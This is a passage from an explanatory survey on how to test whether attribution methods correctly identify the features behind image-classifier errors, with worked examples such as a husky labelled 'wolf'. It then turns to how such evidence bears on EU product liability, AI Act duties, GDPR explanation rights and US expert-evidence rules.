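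This weakens the evidence from the horse photographs, where a saliency map highlighted a source tag. The map might have highlighted the tag even if the classifier had ignored it. But Lapuschkin and colleagues also removed the tag and saw the label change, and that result does not depend on the map. ReX masks parts of the image and reruns the classifier. The five methods that Clark and colleagues tested do not, so the results do not apply directly to ReX. A masking tool could still be wrong for other reasons, for example if the classifier responds to the sharp edges of the masks.

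*Hide and Seek* (2026) tests attribution methods on a planted shortcut of varying strength. Researchers added a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, to between 0 and 100 percent of the training images in steps of 10, and trained a separate classifier at each rate. As the classifiers relied more on the block and less on real concepts, a good method should have given those concepts less importance, so the correlation between importance and reliance should have been close to 1. For TCAV, it was −0.42 on one dataset and 0.27 on the other, but with only 11 classifiers, chance alone can easily produce either figure. Another concept-based method had a correlation of −0.84 on the second dataset, which is strong but in the wrong direction. Its importance scores rose sharply for the classifier trained with the block in every image, even though that classifier could hardly recognise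 anything without the block.

### Whether explanations help people find the fault

A correct attribution is useful only if someone can interpret it. The most direct evidence on errors comes from *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* In this study, 150 online workers saw misclassified images with their correct labels and had to pick the wrong label that the classifier had given. Workers who also saw visual interpretations guessed about 10 percent less accurately than those who did not.

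Studies of image classifiers in general have found little connection between an explanation's computed scores and its usefulness to people. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. Colin and colleagues asked people to learn from saliency maps and then predict a classifier's output on new images. They found no clear link between a map's faithfulness score and how well people predicted, and on some datasets the link was negative. Kares and colleagues compared three kinds of saliency map on ImageNet, and which kind did best depended on whether they used computed scores, people's performance or people's own ratings. However, Morrison and colleagues found that wrong explanations made people worse at identifying birds, especially non-experts.

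These studies either compared methods whose maps also looked different or contrasted right explanations with clearly wrong ones. Baer and colleagues instead varied correctness in steps. They showed 200 participants charts of data over time, each with a highlighted stretch that supposedly showed what a simulated AI had used to choose between two classes. Across four groups, the highlight overlapped the true stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent. Participants had 20 practice rounds with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer in 20 more without feedback. They could not rely on everyday knowledge to read the charts, as they might with photographs.

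Participants' predictions were less accurate when the explanations were 70 percent correct than when they were fully correct, but no less accurate at 55 percent than at 70. The comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance, and a few who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. People's ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only when the explanations were fully correct.

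The task was predicting outputs from charts, so the percentages do not apply to finding faults in image classifiers, but two of the findings still matter to an investigator. A small advantage in a tool's computed score may make no difference to the people who read its maps. A reader's confidence is also a poor check on an explanation, because it no longer reflects real understanding when the explanation is faulty.

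### A protocol for testing a method on errors

The experiments above contain most of the parts of a good test, though none combines them all. The following protocol measures how often a method names the cause of an error and how often it names an innocent feature:

1. Choose a mark, such as a hospital's marker, and train two groups of networks. In the first group's training images, the mark usually accompanies one label. In the second, it appears equally often with every label. Train several networks in each group, and vary how strongly the mark predicts the label.
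2. Add the mark to new images that belong to other classes, and run the networks in the first group. Keep an image if the network labels the clean version correctly and the marked version wrongly. The mark is a but-for cause of each of these errors.
3. Collect comparison errors from the second group, using images where the mark is visible but the network gives the same wrong label without it.
4. Decide in advance what counts as naming the mark. For a method that returns a set of pixels, the rule might be that at least half of them lie inside it.
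5. Give the person running the method the marked images and the networks, but not the clean versions or the group each network came from.
6. Replace the blamed pixels with those of the clean image, and record whether the label becomes correct.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) shows that the filtering in step 2 is practical. Working with classifiers that take both images and text, its researchers planted a hospital marker as a shortcut for "abnormal" in 6 percent of studies. Of the inputs with the shortcut, they kept only those where the classifier followed it despite evidence against it, then measured how well attribution methods separated these from inputs without a shortcut.

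The comparison errors come from the second group because the mark might be a back-up cause in the first. If a network trained to depend on the mark gives the same wrong label without it, another feature may have been enough to cause the error, but the mark may also have been enough by itself. Counting an attribution to the mark as false would then unfairly penalize the method.

Suppose that two methods each examine 200 errors of each kind, with these invented results:

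| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Names the mark when it caused the error | 180 of 200 (90%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Names the mark when it did not | 60 of 200 (30%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Share of attributions to the mark that are right, if it causes 10% of errors | 25% | 61% |
| The same share, if it causes 50% of errors | 75% | 93% |

Most published tests report only the first row, where Method A looks better, but an attribution from Method B is much stronger evidence. When Method A attributes an error to the mark, the odds that the mark was the cause are multiplied by the first rate divided by the second, which is 90/30 = 3. For Method B, the factor is 70/5 = 14. If the mark causes 10 percent of errors, the odds start at 1 to 9. An attribution from Method A raises them to 3 to 9, or 25 percent, and one from Method B raises them to 14 to 9, or 61 percent.

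A single compact mark is an easy target for tools that search for regions, so the test should also include causes of other kinds:

| Planted cause | Correct attribution | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Two marks, each enough for the wrong label | Either mark | Masking one, seeing no change and ruling it out |
| A mark that misleads only together with a certain background | The combination | Reporting the mark alone |
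| The brightness of the whole picture | Brightness | Picking out one bright region |
| The absence of a mark | The missing mark | Blaming something that is present |

The rate in one row should not be used as an estimate for another. A tool that finds 90 percent of compact marks might find hardly any missing marks, and an average over all the rows would hide this difference.

With 200 errors, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about 4 percentage points for a rate of 90 percent and 6 for a rate of 30 percent. These margins are too narrow if all the errors come from one network, since a network that has learned an odd version of the shortcut will repeat it in every image. The tester should calculate the rates for each network separately and base the margins on how much the rates vary between networks.

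## Objections to an attribution, and how to meet them

Someone who disputes an attribution can challenge the method behind it, even if that method did well in tests with planted causes. There are four main objections. Two are mathematical and concern how much an explanation can reveal about a complex classifier. The third is about what people read into an importance score, and the fourth is about who chose the explanation.

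### Whether a score predicts the effect of a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a feature's importance score alone is enough to predict how the classifier would react if that feature changed. Its theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output for some baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, whenever a classifier adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the classifier's responses to small changes on the way from the baseline to the image.

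An invented example with a single feature shows the problem. The feature is the brightness of the snow, from 0 to 1. The photograph has a brightness of 0.5 and the baseline is 0. Completeness then fixes the score, which must equal the output at 0.5 minus the output at 0. Four classifiers might give these outputs for "wolf":

| Classifier | At 0 (baseline) | At 0.4 | At 0.5 (photograph) | At 0.6 | Importance score |
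|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |

A score of 0.4 does not indicate whether slightly brighter snow would raise the "wolf" output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Classifiers A and D respond identically to small changes in the photograph, yet their scores differ.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of features, and for any two reactions that a user wants to tell apart. They treat the user's conclusion as a test. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of recognising the first reaction, taken over all classifiers that react that way, and its specificity is the same for the second reaction. For any test that uses only the scores,

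sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss also achieves 1. The proof requires the possible classifiers to include some that react as specified near the image but behave differently further away, as A to D do. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition.

The theorem describes the worst case, so networks trained in practice might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this in two ways. For a very simple family of functions, axⁿ − x with a random a, they prove that the sign of the score gives the wrong direction between 25 and 50 percent of the time at x = 1, given a suitable baseline. They also trained ten networks on each of three image collections and changed single pixels by up to 10 percent of their range. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LIME and plain gradients all predicted how the networks' outputs would change about as well as guessing.

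Changing one pixel slightly is very different from replacing a patch of snow, so these experiments provide little evidence about how well a SHAP map predicts the effect of masking a region. Vermeire and Martens tested something closer to an investigator's question when they masked SHAP's highest-ranked segments in cat photographs and found that the label often stayed the same.

Running the classifier on the changed image avoids the theorem, because nobody has to infer the reaction from a score. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate what this costs. Suppose the user changes one pixel by up to δ and wants to detect any reaction of at least ε, and the output can change by at most L per unit of input. Then n random trials produce no false alarms and detect a real reaction with probability

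1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five trials are enough for a detection rate of 92 percent. For ten pixels together, the researchers estimate that exceeding 90 percent takes roughly 20,000 trials, and the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

Showing that one particular change matters takes a single run, while ruling out every change of a certain kind takes many. If replacing the snow with grass changes the label from "wolf" to "husky", the snow passes the correction test for that replacement. It is much harder to show that the collar played no part, because some untested change to it, perhaps combined with a change elsewhere, might have altered the label. An investigator should therefore report a negative finding as a list of the changes tried.

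The theorem does not cover ReX's scores, because they need not add up to any particular total. They may still be an unreliable guide to untested changes. Bilodeau and colleagues write that nobody has yet established mathematically when masking methods are reliable.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility proof, that scores for individual features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, though scores for whole groups can succeed. The husky's ears and muzzle are a similar case, since they change the label only when masked together.

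### Whether an explanation rules anything out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much one explanation teaches its recipient about a classifier. They start with F, the set of all classifiers that the recipient considers possible. Learning the output for one image narrows F to F_predict, the classifiers that give the same output for that image. Learning the explanation narrows it further to F_explain, the classifiers for which that explanation would also be valid. The explanation is informative if

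R_n(F_explain) < R_n(F_predict)

R_n is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels:

R_n(F) = E[ sup_{f ∈ F} (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

To compute the Rademacher complexity of a class of functions F, one draws n random inputs xᵢ, gives each a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, measures how closely the best function in F can match those labels, and averages the result over many draws. If the classifiers consistent with an explanation can fit random labels as well as the full class could, the explanation has ruled out nothing substantial.

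Many popular explanations fail this test when the set of possible classifiers is large. SHAP values are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, and gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general. A counterfactual consisting of one input with a different label also fails, because a flexible set of classifiers can fit any labels on n random inputs and still give one extra input the required label.

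Günther and colleagues do not discuss sufficient sets, but the same reasoning applies to a set found with one masking value. The claim that the snow and ears are sufficient under black fill specifies the label of one masked image. If the set is minimal, the recipient also learns that the snow alone, the ears alone and the fully black image do not get that label. A flexible classifier could label those four images as required and behave in any way on other photographs, so the sufficient set is uninformative under this definition. Repeating the test with grey, blurred and grassy fills does not change this, because it only adds a few more images whose labels are known.

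An explanation can be informative if the investigator knows something about the classifier, such as a limit on how fast its output can change. The score for one image then restricts the scores of similar images. Günther and colleagues cite work showing that accurate image classifiers can have smooth outputs, but investigators usually have to explain a network that someone else built without any such guarantee.

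The other way is to make the explanation cover a region instead of a point. Suppose the classifier outputs "wolf" for every image in which the snow and ear pixels stay within certain ranges, whatever the other pixels contain. This claim rules out every classifier that makes an exception, so it is informative however large the set of possible classifiers is. It resembles Kelly and Chockler's stricter kind of sufficiency, but it also lets the snow and ear pixels vary somewhat. As with that kind of sufficiency, an investigator can test it only by sampling.

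"Uninformative" has a narrow meaning here, however. If a classifier returns "wolf" for 99 percent of the images in a region, anyone who knows this can usually predict the label of the next random image from that region. Yet Günther and colleagues prove that a rule with any exceptions is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, because the exceptions could always include the n inputs used to calculate the complexity. Evidence from sampling can therefore be useful even when it is uninformative in their sense. If an investigator places the snow and ears in front of 300 randomly chosen backgrounds and gets "wolf" every time, the usual calculation gives 95 percent confidence that no more than about 1 percent of such backgrounds would change the label.

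The objection also affects some claims more than others. If replacing the snow corrected the label, that result holds however the classifier behaves on other images. Günther and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that nobody can judge an explanation algorithm if each explanation is considered only on its own. This is a good argument against choosing a tool based on isolated results. For a single disputed error, it mainly means that the investigator should not extend the finding to other photographs without testing them.

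### Important features with no link to the correct label

An explanation that highlights the background does not prove that the background was associated with the label in the training data, though people often conclude that it was. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues show this in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024). Their simplest example has a correct label Y and two features, X₁ and X₂, where X₂ is independent of Y and X₁ = Y − X₂.

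To put this in terms of photographs, let Y be 1 for a pale animal and −1 for a dark one. Let X₂ be 1 in shade and −1 in sunlight, and let X₁ be how bright the fur looks. The four combinations are equally common:

| Animal | Light | Y | X₂ (shade) | X₁ (fur brightness) | X₁ + X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | Shade | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pale | Sun | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Dark | Shade | −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
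| Dark | Sun | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Shade alone doesn't help identify the animal, because it is equally common with both kinds. Fur brightness alone gives the right answer at most 75 percent of the time, since a pale animal in shade looks the same as a dark one in sunlight. Adding the two features gives the right answer every time, so the best linear classifier gives them equal weight. For the pale animal in shade, the Shapley values are 0 for fur brightness and 1 for shade, even though shade has no statistical link to the label.

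Haufe and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor variable because it helps the classifier by cancelling noise in another feature. In their second example, the two features have correlated noise, and only the first is related to the label. If the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8, their formula gives optimal weights of 0.70 for the first feature and −0.71 for the suppressor. They report that LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and counterfactual explanations all assign importance to suppressors. They suggest that lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the subject could act as suppressors in photographs.

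It is unclear how often this misleads people in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that various methods failed to rate suppressors as unimportant in simulated data, but it describes the practical effect as hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields. It recommends simulations with realistic data from the field in question.

A suppressor can still cause an error. Suppose a dark animal stands in sunlight in front of a shaded wall, and the classifier measures shade from the wall. The fur brightness is 0 and the measured shade is 1, so their sum is 1 and the classifier wrongly returns "pale". If an editor makes the wall look sunlit, the measured shade becomes −1 and the classifier correctly returns "dark". The shaded wall was therefore a but-for cause of the error, even though shade has no link to the correct label.

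It would be a mistake to then call the shade a shortcut. Developers often repair a shortcut by making the classifier ignore the feature, but here that would reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs from 100 to 75 percent. A better repair would be to measure the light on the animal itself. To tell whether a feature is a shortcut, developers can count how often it appears with each label in the training images. A shortcut would be more common with one label, whereas the shade would be equally common with both.

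Another check is to change the light on the whole scene, both animal and wall. The effects on X₁ and X₂ then cancel out, and the classifier's output stays the same. Changing the wall alone alters the output. An investigator who tried only the second edit might wrongly conclude that the classifier confuses shaded animals with pale ones.

### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

The objections so far would apply even if everyone wanted to find the true cause. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers cases where the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. For example, a developer facing a claim for damages might rather blame an unusual object in the customer's photograph than a defect in the training data. The developer may not need to say anything false,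 because there are often many defensible explanations to choose from. Explanations can also be manipulated.

Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that affect the result: the explanation algorithm, its settings, the exact classifier, and the reference data with which some algorithms compare the case. They demonstrate the effects on tables of personal and medical data:

- On a credit dataset with 20 features, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.
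- Two models trained on a diabetes dataset agreed on 94 percent of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each.
- In a constructed example, switching the reference data from one group to the whole population moved almost all the importance from one feature to another.

Someone explaining an image classifier's output has similar freedom to choose how to divide the picture, which masking value and random seed to use, and which of several sufficient sets to report. In the earlier husky example, an explainer who wanted to keep blame off the training data could use only black fill and report that masking the fence corrected the label. The report would be true, even though the results with the other three fills did not support blaming the fence.

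Even with a fairly accurate method, an investigator who tries many analyses has a good chance of finding one that attributes the error to the wrong feature. Suppose that five tools and four masking values give 20 possible analyses, and that each has a 5 percent chance of attributing the error to a given feature that did not cause it. If the analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Analyses of the same image overlap, so the true figure would probably be lower, but someone who sees only the chosen result cannot tell how many others the investigator discarded.

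Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complex classifier has no unique true reason for a decision, so a recipient cannot show that an explanation is the wrong one. This argument is convincing when several explanations are true at once, as when two separate patches are each sufficient for the label. It is less convincing when an explanation includes a testable claim. For example, a developer might say that the fence was necessary for the error. If the label stays "wolf" after a clean replacement of the fence, that claim is false for that replacement. The experiments with backdoors also show that some errors have one known cause, and an explanation that leaves it out is a bad one.

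### Limiting the explainer's choice

The simplest safeguard is to fix the method before anyone sees a result. The parties can write down the classifier version, tool, settings, masking values, random seeds and comparison label, and agree on what would count as a positive finding. This prevents whoever runs the analysis from running 20 analyses and reporting only one. It works less well if that person has already studied similar errors and knows which features each tool tends to identify as causes. The parties can reduce that advantage by choosing the tool, preferably with a neutral expert, based on how well it finds deliberately planted causes.

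The explainer should also report every minimal set the search found, and any limit on running time or overlap between sets that may have kept the search from finding others. If there are hundreds of sets, a summary of how often each region appears is easier to read, with the full list attached. The same applies to the results for each masking value and seed.

These rules still rely on the explainer to run the tests honestly. Bordt and colleagues therefore recommend that an examiner who can send inputs to the classifier should ignore the provider's explanation and test the classifier directly. They accept that such tests may resemble explanation algorithms, as long as the examiner designs and runs them. An examiner can use ReX and the correction test in this way because both need only outputs from the classifier version that made the error, preferably with confidence scores.

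Bordt and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out which legally relevant properties an examiner can establish from outputs alone. Even with access to the source code and training data, an examiner may find it hard to argue that one reasonable setting was wrong and another right. Testing also takes money and expertise, which the person affected by an error may not have.

### Explanation cards

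People who cannot run their own tests need to know an explanation's limits. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that the provider attach a card describing how far the explanation holds and which conclusions a reader may draw from it. In one of their examples, a model refuses someone a loan and the explanation suggests saving 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, the advice still holds if the applicant saves more, but may fail if they open a checking account or change jobs.

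The card also answers the earlier objection that a single counterfactual is uninformative. Let x_C be the suggested input and t the score needed for approval. The counterfactual is stable if there are limits l and u on either side of x_C such that

f(x) ≥ t for every x between l and u

Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative if it is stable or if the same change would work for all sufficiently similar applicants, and uninformative otherwise. The card gives the size of the range, so the reader can see when an explanation is technically stable but holds only for tiny changes.

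Their second card is for SHAP. In one example, a plot of SHAP values suggested that a patient's predicted risk of heart disease would rise with age, but it fell. The card shows the range of changes in the prediction when age varies for the patient and 50 similar ones. If that range is too wide, the card warns the doctor not to read the plot as the effect of age.

Both cards are for tabular data. An earlier proposal, saliency cards, covers image methods, but explanation cards are written for people without technical training. Adapting them to image classifiers would take some work, because a provider can read the exact limits from a small decision tree but can only sample the possible changes to a photograph. An invented card for the husky might read:

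> The classifier labelled this husky "wolf". When an image editor replaced the snow with bare ground, the label became "husky" in 70 of 100 edits. When the editor redrew the snow as snow, the label became "husky" in 12 of 100. Blurring the snow did not correct the label. Making the whole photograph up to 10 percent brighter or darker before editing changed the difference between the two rates by no more than 5 percentage points. These results apply only to this photograph and this version of the classifier. They do not show how often snow causes errors, or whether removing another feature would also have corrected the label.

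The provider writes the card and has a stake in the result, so it could still choose favourable tests or a narrow range. But a card with specific numbers is easier to challenge than a heat map. Someone with access to the classifier can repeat the edits within the stated limits, and a clearly different result would count against the card whichever explanation method the two sides prefer. It is still unknown whether cards help people without such access, since Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

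## What courts and regulators ask about the cause of an error

An attribution usually reaches a court as part of a claim that one party's product or decision harmed someone else. Proving that snow made a classifier return "wolf" supports only part of that claim.

In an invented example, a company sells a camera system that closes a farm gate when a wolf approaches. A man walks his husky through the gate on a snowy day, the classifier labels the dog "wolf", and the gate closes and breaks his hand. He sues the company.

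### From the feature to the harm

The man's account has three causal links:

1. **Feature to label:** the snow made the classifier return "wolf".
2. **Label to decision:** the label made the controller close the gate.
3. **Decision to harm:** the closing gate broke his hand.

Any of these causal links can fail. If a motion sensor would have closed the gate anyway, the label made no difference. If the man had already broken his hand in a fall, the gate did not cause the fracture.

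The second link also determines which labels matter. The correction test requires the classifier to return "husky", but suppose the gate closes only for "wolf". In the three-label version of the husky example, masking the snow changes the label to "malamute", which is still wrong but would have prevented the injury. If the gate opens only for "husky", masking the snow would not have prevented it. The controller may also require a minimum confidence, in which case an edit could prevent the injury without changing the label. An expert should therefore run each edited image through both the classifier and the controller's rule, and record whether the gate would have closed.

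Uncertainty about each link also compounds. If each of the three links has a probability of 0.75 and they are independent, the probability that all three hold is 0.75³, or about 0.42. Legal scholars disagree about whether courts should multiply probabilities in this way. An expert can leave that question to the court by reporting the evidence for each link separately.

### Changing the picture and changing the product

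Lawyers and computer scientists both use the but-for test, but they usually change different things when they apply it. ReX changes the photograph and keeps the classifier the same. A court deciding a product liability claim has to imagine the same man, dog and snow with a non-defective product, because the company is responsible for the product.

Masking the snow is therefore evidence of how the classifier works, but it does not establish whether a defect caused the injury. The retraining experiment described earlier is better evidence on that question because it changes the classifier and keeps the photograph the same. If networks trained on balanced data also return "wolf", the imbalance in the original training data probably did not cause the injury, even though the snow was a but-for cause of the label.

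The claimant does not have to prove any of this with certainty. American civil cases usually require a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not, while criminal cases require proof beyond reasonable doubt. In Europe, national law sets the general standard. The probability of necessity of 0.80 calculated earlier for huskies on snow is above the American civil threshold. However, judges are often reluctant to decide a case on group statistics alone, which is another reason to rerun the disputed photograph where possible.

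### But-for causes and the NESS test

Courts need an alternative to the but-for test when several causes would each have been enough, as with the lightning and the arsonist's match. One well-known proposal is the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed and named in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a condition counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the result.

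This is close to the definition of a minimal sufficient set. Let N be all the regions of a photograph, A some of them, and f(A) the label when only A is visible. For a region p in A, the two tests are:

- NESS form: f(A) = "wolf" and f(A without p) ≠ "wolf"
- But-for form: f(N) = "wolf" and f(N without p) ≠ "wolf"

Every pixel or region p in a minimal sufficient set A satisfies the NESS form. The first condition holds because A is sufficient, and the second holds because A is minimal. The but-for form is the special case of the NESS form in which A is the whole photograph.

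The two tests give different answers for the two-label husky example:

| Region | NESS form | But-for form |
|---|---|---|
| Snow (S) | Yes | Yes |
| Ears (E) | Yes, with the snow | No |
| Muzzle (M) | Yes, with the snow | No |
| Collar (C) | No | No |

An expert who reports only one of ReX's sets, such as the snow and ears, has shown that each region in that set has the NESS form. A lawyer could easily but wrongly conclude from this that the classifier would have answered "husky" without the ears.

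The NESS form can also include far too many causes. For the classifier that checks whether half of the pixels are green, every pixel of an entirely green image belongs to some minimal sufficient set, so every pixel counts as a cause. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, uses the but-for test as its general rule but also recognizes multiple causes when each alone would have been enough. It handles a similar problem among people by excluding liability for anyone who made only a trivial contribution to a sufficient set. A degree of responsibility could help show that a pixel's contribution was small, although no legal rule sets the score that counts as trivial.

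Masking creates a further difficulty because the NESS test concerns conditions that really existed, and the photograph had no black background. In the earlier variant where the collar alone produces "wolf" against black, the collar has the NESS form under that mask, although it contributed nothing to the label of the full photograph. An expert who relies on the test should therefore also use realistic backgrounds.

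The answer also depends on how one describes the result. If the result is "any label except 'husky'" in the three-label example, the minimal sufficient sets are {C}, {S, E} and {S, M}. All four regions then have the NESS form and none has the but-for form. The collar has the NESS form because it is a back-up, like Billy's rock: it would have produced "malamute" if the classifier had not output "wolf". Describing the result as the label "wolf" excludes the collar, and this is the right description for the man at the gate if only "wolf" closes the gate.

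### Product liability in the European Union

The main European rules are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. Its definition of a product includes software. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as some damage to property and data. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, so an investigator needs to establish when the classifier was first sold.

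The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several presumptions can make this easier to prove:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
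| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

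The defendant can rebut any of them.

With these presumptions, the man at the gate may not need to identify the responsible pixels. If a court accepts that the gate obviously malfunctioned when it closed on a person with a dog, the court will presume a defect. It would also presume that the defect caused his broken hand, because that is the kind of damage one would expect from such a defect. The directive also lists the failure of a product meant to prevent damage as a sign of defectiveness. This would include a camera that fails to detect a person it was sold to protect.

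A single wrong label will not always be enough, because nobody can expect a classifier to be right every time. If the malfunction was not obvious, the last presumption in the table matters. Under the directive, technical and scientific complexity can make proof excessively difficult, and most neural networks are complex in this way. The claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, and a few well-controlled edits of the photograph could help show this.

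Better attribution tools might weaken this presumption. If a tool can analyse an image in seconds, a defendant could argue that finding the cause is not excessively difficult. The claimant could answer that the tool finds the pixels behind a label, while a defect may lie in training data that only the defendant has, and that an independent expert's analysis still costs money.

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, such as negligence. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output or its failure to produce one. This would have helped claimants, who find that link the hardest part to prove without inside knowledge of the system. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so national law still governs fault-based claims.

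### When the responsible feature matters

Feature-level attribution matters most when a presumption does not apply or when the defendant tries to rebut one. There are four common situations.

**Proving a defect in the design.** If the developer says the error was rare and unavoidable, the claimant can respond with evidence that the classifier regularly mistakes dogs on snow for wolves. The developer also has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the developer's control, though member states may exclude this defence. The developer would find this defence difficult to use if a standard test on snowy photographs would have revealed the shortcut.

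The company might say that mud on the lens caused the error. An expert can test this by replacing only the muddy area with the same part of an earlier, clean frame. If the label stays "wolf", the mud was not a but-for cause. If it changes to "husky", the company may still be liable, because courts have to take reasonably foreseeable use into account, and an outdoor camera will get dirty. The claimant's own fault can reduce or remove the company's liability. A third party's act, such as a stranger smearing the lens, cannot reduce it if a defect also contributed to the damage.

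The injured man can claim the full amount from the gate's manufacturer even if the defect was in a classifier bought from another company. The manufacturer can then try to recover money from that company. The location of the fault matters here because the supplier has a defence if the defect came from the design of the whole product or from the manufacturer's instructions. For example, the manufacturer may have cropped each frame so tightly that the dog's head was missing. The expert can test this by running the classifier on the uncropped frame, and a correct label would suggest that the crop caused the error. Under the directive, a manufacturer can agree by contract not to recover money from a very small software supplier.

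A discrimination claim may depend on whether a protected trait such as skin colour influenced the classifier's output or whether the classifier made more errors for one group without using the trait. An attribution can help distinguish these cases, but only if the image edit behind it changes skin colour without also changing the lighting or the face. Some discrimination laws also cover practices that harm one group more than another, whatever the reason. Under those laws, the difference in error rates may matter more than the cause of any single error.

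In many other cases, attributing the error to a feature adds little. A hospital whose scanner software missed a large, obvious tumour may owe compensation whether the software ignored the tumour's shape or its position.

### Duties to explain under the AI Act and data protection law

Regulators can ask how a classifier works before anyone brings a claim. Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that may create risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The article does not prescribe saliency maps, sufficient sets or any other method.

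Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so it mostly concerns the link between label and decision. An organisation could comply by explaining that a face match led an officer to refuse entry, without knowing which pixels produced the match.

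These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponed duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products that EU safety law already covers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that a stand-alone system already on the market by 2 December 2027 will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, and that a separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities.

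It is less clear whether Article 86 was postponed. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* describes the postponed requirements as those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 13 is in Section 2, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, which suggests that its date did not change. However, the right in Article 86 exists only for high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in Section 1. A company could therefore argue that Article 86 has no practical effect until December 2027.

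The delay could also affect claims for damages. A court can presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety rule, but a claimant cannot rely on AI Act duties that do not yet apply.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions about them. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, which began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible for the assessment must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of his data it used and how.

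The judges held that handing over an algorithm is not enough to comply, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. They also rejected general principles, because the information must relate to the individual case, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. They suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and an edited photograph could provide one when the relevant personal data is a face image.

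The right covers personal data, so it would rarely help the owner of a misclassified husky. It concerns how the company reached its result, not whether the result was correct. If the company says the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

### Expert evidence in the United States

In American federal courts, an expert who attributes an error to a feature has to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party calling the expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony:

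- will help the judge or jury
- rests on sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
- applies those methods reliably to the case

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether a method is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether standards govern its use, and whether the field accepts it. Judges do not have to treat these as a checklist.

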